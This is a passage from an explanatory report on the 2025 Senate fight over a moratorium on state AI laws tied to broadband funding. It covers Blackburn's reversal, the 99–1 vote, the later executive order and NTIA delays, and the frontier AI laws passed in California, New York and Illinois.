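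By 30 June, Cruz's office accepted that a state could lose its older funding if it took the extra money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). Cantwell's office now objected that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan unless the plan included the new money. This was more a prediction about Lutnick's behaviour than a reading of the text. Lutnick had given her some grounds for it by posting that the bill would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", which an optional grant programme could do only if every state joined.

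The head of NTIA would be in charge of the condition. Democratic committee aides pointed out to Axios that Trump's nominee for that job, Arielle Roth, was a former Cruz staffer. Her past work for Cruz gave opponents a reason to distrust promises of restraint, but it doesn't show that she or Cruz had planned to use the older money as leverage.

The lawyers found another problem that got much less attention. The text barred a participating state from enforcing its AI laws and didn't make losing funds the only penalty. An AI company could therefore probably ask a federal court to block a state law, or use the pause as a defence when a state sued it. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, argued that giving outside companies this right could not be a necessary condition of a grant between the federal government and a state. On the afternoon of 30 June,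 they still considered the problem unfixed. MacDonough had apparently not ruled on it.

### What Montana and New York stood to gain and lose

NTIA announced the original BEAD allocations in June 2023. Montana got $629 million and New York $665 million, although New York has about 17 times as many people. The last Senate text had no separate formula for the new money, so the estimates below assume that NTIA would divide the $475 million left after the set-aside in the same proportions as the original fund.

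| State | Original BEAD allocation | Estimated share of the new money | Original allocation per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana | $629 million | $7.0 million | about $550 |
| New York | $665 million | $7.4 million | about $33 |

On these figures, each state would risk about $90 of existing funding for every new dollar it accepted. That was a bad deal for any state with an AI law it wanted to enforce. New York could easily have refused, since its legislature had just passed a bill on the safety of frontier models and $7 million is little money for a state its size. Montana could also have refused, if refusing was actually safe.

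If the pause was as voluntary as Cruz said, few states with serious AI laws would have accepted it, and most of the patchwork of state laws he complained about would have remained. To produce anything close to a national standard, the condition had to apply to the older money too. But the more of that money it covered, the harder it was to present as an ordinary term of a $500 million grant.

If the Commerce Department did find a way to use the older money, rural states would be affected most. The BEAD statute divides most of the fund according to how many homes and businesses lack adequate internet service, so sparsely populated states get far more per person. Alaska and West Virginia had even more at stake per resident than Montana, and all three vote Republican. Stephanie Weiner, a former chief counsel of NTIA, warned in the Tech Policy Press article *Senate May Force States to Choose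 Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* that rural communities could end up without internet access or without protection from AI, depending on what their state chose.

Cruz's own state, Texas, also risked losing money. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported on 27 June that Governor Greg Abbott had just signed a sweeping AI law, which would probably have put the state's share of the new $500 million in jeopardy. If the department could reach the older money as well, Texas could also lose its $3.3 billion allocation, the largest in the country.

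### The executive order of December 2025

The Senate removed the pause on 1 July, but the administration kept the idea of tying broadband money to state AI laws. Its AI Action Plan, published later that month, proposed revoking broadband funding from states whose AI laws were too burdensome, according to StateScoop's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Trump signed an executive order to that effect on 11 December 2025, with Cruz and Lutnick beside him.

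By then, the Commerce Department's new rules favoured the cheapest technology over fibre-optic cable, and the states' building plans left about $21 billion of the $42.5 billion fund unused. States hoped to spend this money on other things, such as digital skills and emergency call systems. These are the "non-deployment funds" that the order targeted.

Section 5 of the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to issue a notice making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for this money, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The department would also decide which laws were onerous. The order also directed every federal agency to consider whether it could attach similar conditions to its discretionary grants. A state with such a law already in place might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce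 it while the grant lasted, which is very close to the bargain in Cruz's text.

Unlike the Senate provision, the order covered only the laws that the administration objected to. It also had a weaker legal basis, because Cruz's text would have amended the BEAD statute and the order could not. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, the statute does not clearly let NTIA make the money depend on a state's AI policy.

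NTIA missed the March 2026 deadline for the notice. On 30 June, Roth, who by then was running the agency, told a House subcommittee that NTIA had made "no final decision" on the notice and would comply with the law, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Doris Matsui of California replied that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". Roth promised guidance on the unused money "this summer".

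NTIA issued only part of the guidance. On 3 September, it invited states to propose new construction for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed, but left other uses of the money to "subsequent guidance" (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). The next day, the agency said that guidance would not come right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026).

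*Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that six senators wrote to Lutnick and Roth at the end of the month to demand it. Two were Republicans, Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana. More than six months after the order's deadline, states with and without AI laws were still waiting to learn how they could use the rest of the money.

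## Why did the Senate vote 99–1 to remove it?

The moratorium lost because a few Republican senators joined the Democrats against it. Once those opponents had 51 votes, its supporters gave up and voted to remove it too, including Ted Cruz, who had championed it. The fight was therefore closer than the 99–1 vote, and its outcome depended on one senator, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee.

### The opponents

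State officials were among the first to object in large numbers. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in May, and a later letter reportedly had 37 signatures. By the end of June, 17 Republican governors had also asked Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Speaker Mike Johnson to drop the provision. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led them. The 17 were a majority of the country's Republican governors, according to *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025).

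MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* reported that more than 260 state legislators signed a letter of their own. Half of them were Republicans, according to Transformer. Some had just passed the laws that the moratorium would block. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, complained in Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the moratorium would undo new protections for children two years before her legislature could respond.

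Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also wrote to Congress. One was Megan Garcia of Florida, who had sued a chatbot maker over her 14-year-old son's suicide. She argued that without federal rules, the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products with no accountability. Other groups had narrower worries. A dockworkers' union wanted states to be able to regulate automation in ports, and a road safety group wanted them to keep their rules on driverless cars.

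Groups that work on AI safety helped hold this coalition together. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* credits Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for Law & AI with much of the campaigning. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called the moratorium a "Big Tech power grab". Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued against it in the New York Times in June, and the White House was reportedly annoyed with the company for lobbying against the provision.

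Democrats could not remove the moratorium alone, so its conservative opponents mattered most. Many of them distrusted technology companies because they believed social media firms had stifled speech during the pandemic and around elections. The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, opposed the measure. Daniel Cochrane of Heritage said everyone in the conservative movement wanted to beat China but had "different prescriptions for doing so", according to the Associated Press's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025).

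Marjorie Taylor Greene turned against the moratorium on 3 June. She admitted that she had not known it was in the bill she voted for, and said she would vote against the final bill if it was still there. The House had passed the bill by a single vote, so Republican leaders had to take her seriously.

Four Republican senators opposed the moratorium from the start of the Senate debate, Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. Blackburn was one, and the others were apparently Josh Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, whom Transformer names as rebels.

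### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Blackburn wanted to protect state laws on children's online safety and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which the Nashville music industry had promoted. On 18 June she joined Maria Cantwell and the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington for an online discussion of the moratorium's dangers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. On 29 June she made a deal with Cruz. Politico reported that she did so partly because she thought Cruz would then be more likely to advance her federal bill, the Kids Online Safety Act.

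The deal, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), cut the ban from ten years to five and kept the link to the $500 million in new broadband money. It also named several kinds of law that states could keep enforcing, including those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive practices, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

But even a law of a kind named in the compromise was safe only if it was "generally applicable" and addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The House text had required only equal treatment of comparable systems. Under the compromise, a state could treat AI and everything else alike and still lose in court if a judge thought the law burdened AI too heavily.

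The Institute for Law & AI wrote an analysis that same night showing that the exemptions might not do what Blackburn wanted, and advocacy groups passed it to Senate leaders on Monday. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* quotes a letter signed by more than 130 organisations. They argued that states had written many recent laws to deal with problems that algorithms create, so the laws "burden AI systems by design" and would fail the test. Americans for Responsible Innovation thought even the ELVIS Act would fail it.

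The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* contains Cantwell's own list of laws at risk. A law that makes companies tell people they are talking to a chatbot applies only to AI, so it could hardly count as generally applicable. Dozens of state attorneys general were suing Meta over features they said addicted teenagers, and Cantwell expected the company to call those suits an undue burden on its algorithms. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that so much litigation could lead to a different kind of patchwork.

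Some of this criticism claimed more than the text supported. The letter and Cantwell both said that states would have to prove their laws were not a burden, but the text did not specify who had to prove what. Its mention of voice and likeness would also have given Tennessee a decent argument for the ELVIS Act. But the text never defined "undue", so a company could have raised the defence in almost any case, and the laws Blackburn wanted to save might have spent much of the five years in court.

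### From Monday morning to 4 a.m. on Tuesday

On Monday 30 June the Senate began its vote-a-rama, the long run of amendment votes before the final vote on a reconciliation bill. To remove the moratorium, its opponents had to pass an amendment striking it. A tie would defeat the amendment unless Vice President JD Vance voted for it, which was unlikely. Ties were a real possibility, since three other amendments failed 50–50 in the same session, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025).

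The Democrats had 47 votes, including two independents who usually side with them, so they needed four Republicans. With Hawley and Paul they had 49. That morning, with Blackburn committed to the compromise, the moratorium looked safe.

The fullest account of the next 20 hours is Nguyen, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, which The Verge published in July 2025. It gives roughly this sequence:

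- **8 a.m.** Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to Trump, phoned Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser who hosts the *War Room* show. Davis said the compromise was worse than the original and asked for the first hour of the show to attack it. Later that morning, Bannon told Blackburn that his audience would support her if she dropped the deal.
- **2 p.m.** A tech lobbyist with Republican connections heard that Blackburn would offer an amendment to strike the moratorium.
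- **6 p.m.** Bannon announced on air that she had abandoned the compromise. A Republican aide told reporters that she was still in.
- **8 p.m.** Blackburn confirmed that she was out and called Cruz's provision "not acceptable".
- **9 p.m.** She filed her amendment, with Cantwell as cosponsor. Her vote brought the opponents to 50, one short.
- **About 10 p.m.** Susan Collins of Maine had signed on too, which made 51. "The night is young," Cruz told a reporter.
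- **1 a.m.** Rumour had it that Trump would issue a statement at this hour, giving Republicans cover to keep the moratorium. No statement came.
- **After 4 a.m.** The Senate voted.

This count leaves out Ron Johnson. If he still opposed the moratorium, Blackburn's side already had 51 votes before Collins joined. The Congressional Record also lists Lisa Murkowski of Alaska as a cosponsor but doesn't give the hour she joined. So between 51 and 53 senators probably opposed the moratorium on Monday night.

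### Why Cruz voted against his own provision

Just before the vote, Cruz called up the compromise, said it would have "passed easily" if the other side had not backed out, and withdrew it. He blamed "outside interests" and named China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and a teachers' union leader among those who hated the deal or the moratorium. He did not mention the Republican governors and attorneys general.

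Cruz then suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would not have recorded how each senator voted. He said many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". Blackburn asked for a recorded vote anyway, as Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported.

By then, a vote to keep the moratorium would have achieved nothing except to tie Republican senators to a provision that most of their party's governors opposed. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had defended the moratorium, said Republican leaders wanted a 100–0 vote to reunite their members after Blackburn's reversal and to signal that "this wasn't the real count". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in the blog post *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*.

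Chilson had a motive for making the defeat look narrow, but his explanation fits what Cruz said on the floor. It also fits the leaders' main need, which was to pass the bill. Paul and Thom Tillis of North Carolina had both said they would vote against the bill, so the leaders could lose only one more Republican, according to The Washington Times (2025). They lost Collins, and Vance broke the tie to pass the bill 51–50.

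Tillis cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, and his reason is unclear. *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025) cites a person with knowledge of the matter who said that the vote may have been a mistake. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* instead says, without giving a source, that he was opposing every amendment on principle. Neither explanation comes from Tillis or suggests that he voted to defend the moratorium. According to Chilson, Tillis had hardly been involved in the fight.

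Most of the 52 Republican votes to strike the provision show only that the leaders had given up on it, though Nguyen treats all 52 as a display of the populist right's power.

### What changed Blackburn's mind

Bannon and Davis took credit, and people on both sides of the fight agreed. Republican staffers and conservative tech lobbyists told Nguyen that the two men were entirely responsible for the result. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute said events had "basically" gone as they described. Davis claimed that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon was almost certainly in touch with Blackburn, because he announced her decision two hours before she did.

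But that doesn't prove he persuaded her, and after the article came out, her spokesperson, Audrey Cook, disputed that he had. The denial is weak evidence, though, because few senators would want to admit that a podcast host had changed their vote.

Blackburn herself objected to the moratorium's text. On Monday evening she said it "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", which was close to the 130 organisations' objection to the burden test. On the floor she spoke of "problems with the language" and regretted that the talks had not produced a compromise that protected governors, state legislators and attorneys general. Transformer concludes that she accepted the moratorium while she believed it would spare laws on children and creators, and turned against it when she learned that it might not.

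This explanation is better because it accounts for both why she made the deal and why she broke it. The pressure probably still mattered, since Davis was attacking the compromise on the same day as the letter, and Bannon's promise of support made it less risky for her to break with Cruz. Nobody outside her office can say how much each contributed.

Trump's silence helps explain why Cruz couldn't win anyone back. Cruz told the Senate that Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement", but Trump never said so publicly. Davis says he texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral, despite pressure from David Sacks, Howard Lutnick and Cruz.

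A public endorsement from Trump might well have worked. Adam Thierer told Nguyen on Monday afternoon that many Republicans feared a primary challenge if they opposed Trump's priorities, and if the count really was 51, Cruz needed to win back only one. But only Davis's own account links his texts to Trump's silence. Trump wanted the whole bill passed by 4 July and may simply not have wanted to fight his own supporters over a small part of it.

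Catastrophic risk from AI hardly came up in any of this. Transformer called the result a victory for critics of big technology companies more than for AI safety, and guessed that a moratorium limited to state laws on extreme risks would have passed. That is plausible, at least in Blackburn's case, since such a moratorium would not have affected the laws she cared about.

### The second attempt, on the defence bill

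In the week of the defeat, Brett Guthrie said he would still look for another way to preempt state AI laws. In November 2025, Majority Leader Steve Scalise proposed adding preemption to the defence authorization bill, which Congress passes every year to set military policy. Trump supported the plan, and Cruz was still a vocal advocate of preemption.

Most of the same opponents returned. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis said that "sneaking it into the defense bill is an insult to voters", and Sanders told the plan's backers to drop it, according to Fortune's *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation* (2025). UnHerd (2025) also listed Bannon, Hawley, Paul and Newsom as opponents.

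The defence bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so it required at least seven Democrats even if every Republican voted for it. Cruz had needed no Democratic votes for the budget bill in July. Democrats had little reason to help override state laws without a federal standard to replace them, and holding up a defence bill over AI would have been hard to justify. On 2 December, Scalise said that preemption would not go into the bill and that leaders would look for another place to put it. Nine days later, Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws.

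### The state laws that went ahead

Three states passed the kind of frontier AI law that the moratorium would have blocked. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. Since January 2026, the law has required large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, less than two weeks after Trump's order. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and they can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

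Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

All three laws put duties directly on AI developers, so the House moratorium would have stopped the states from enforcing them until 2035.
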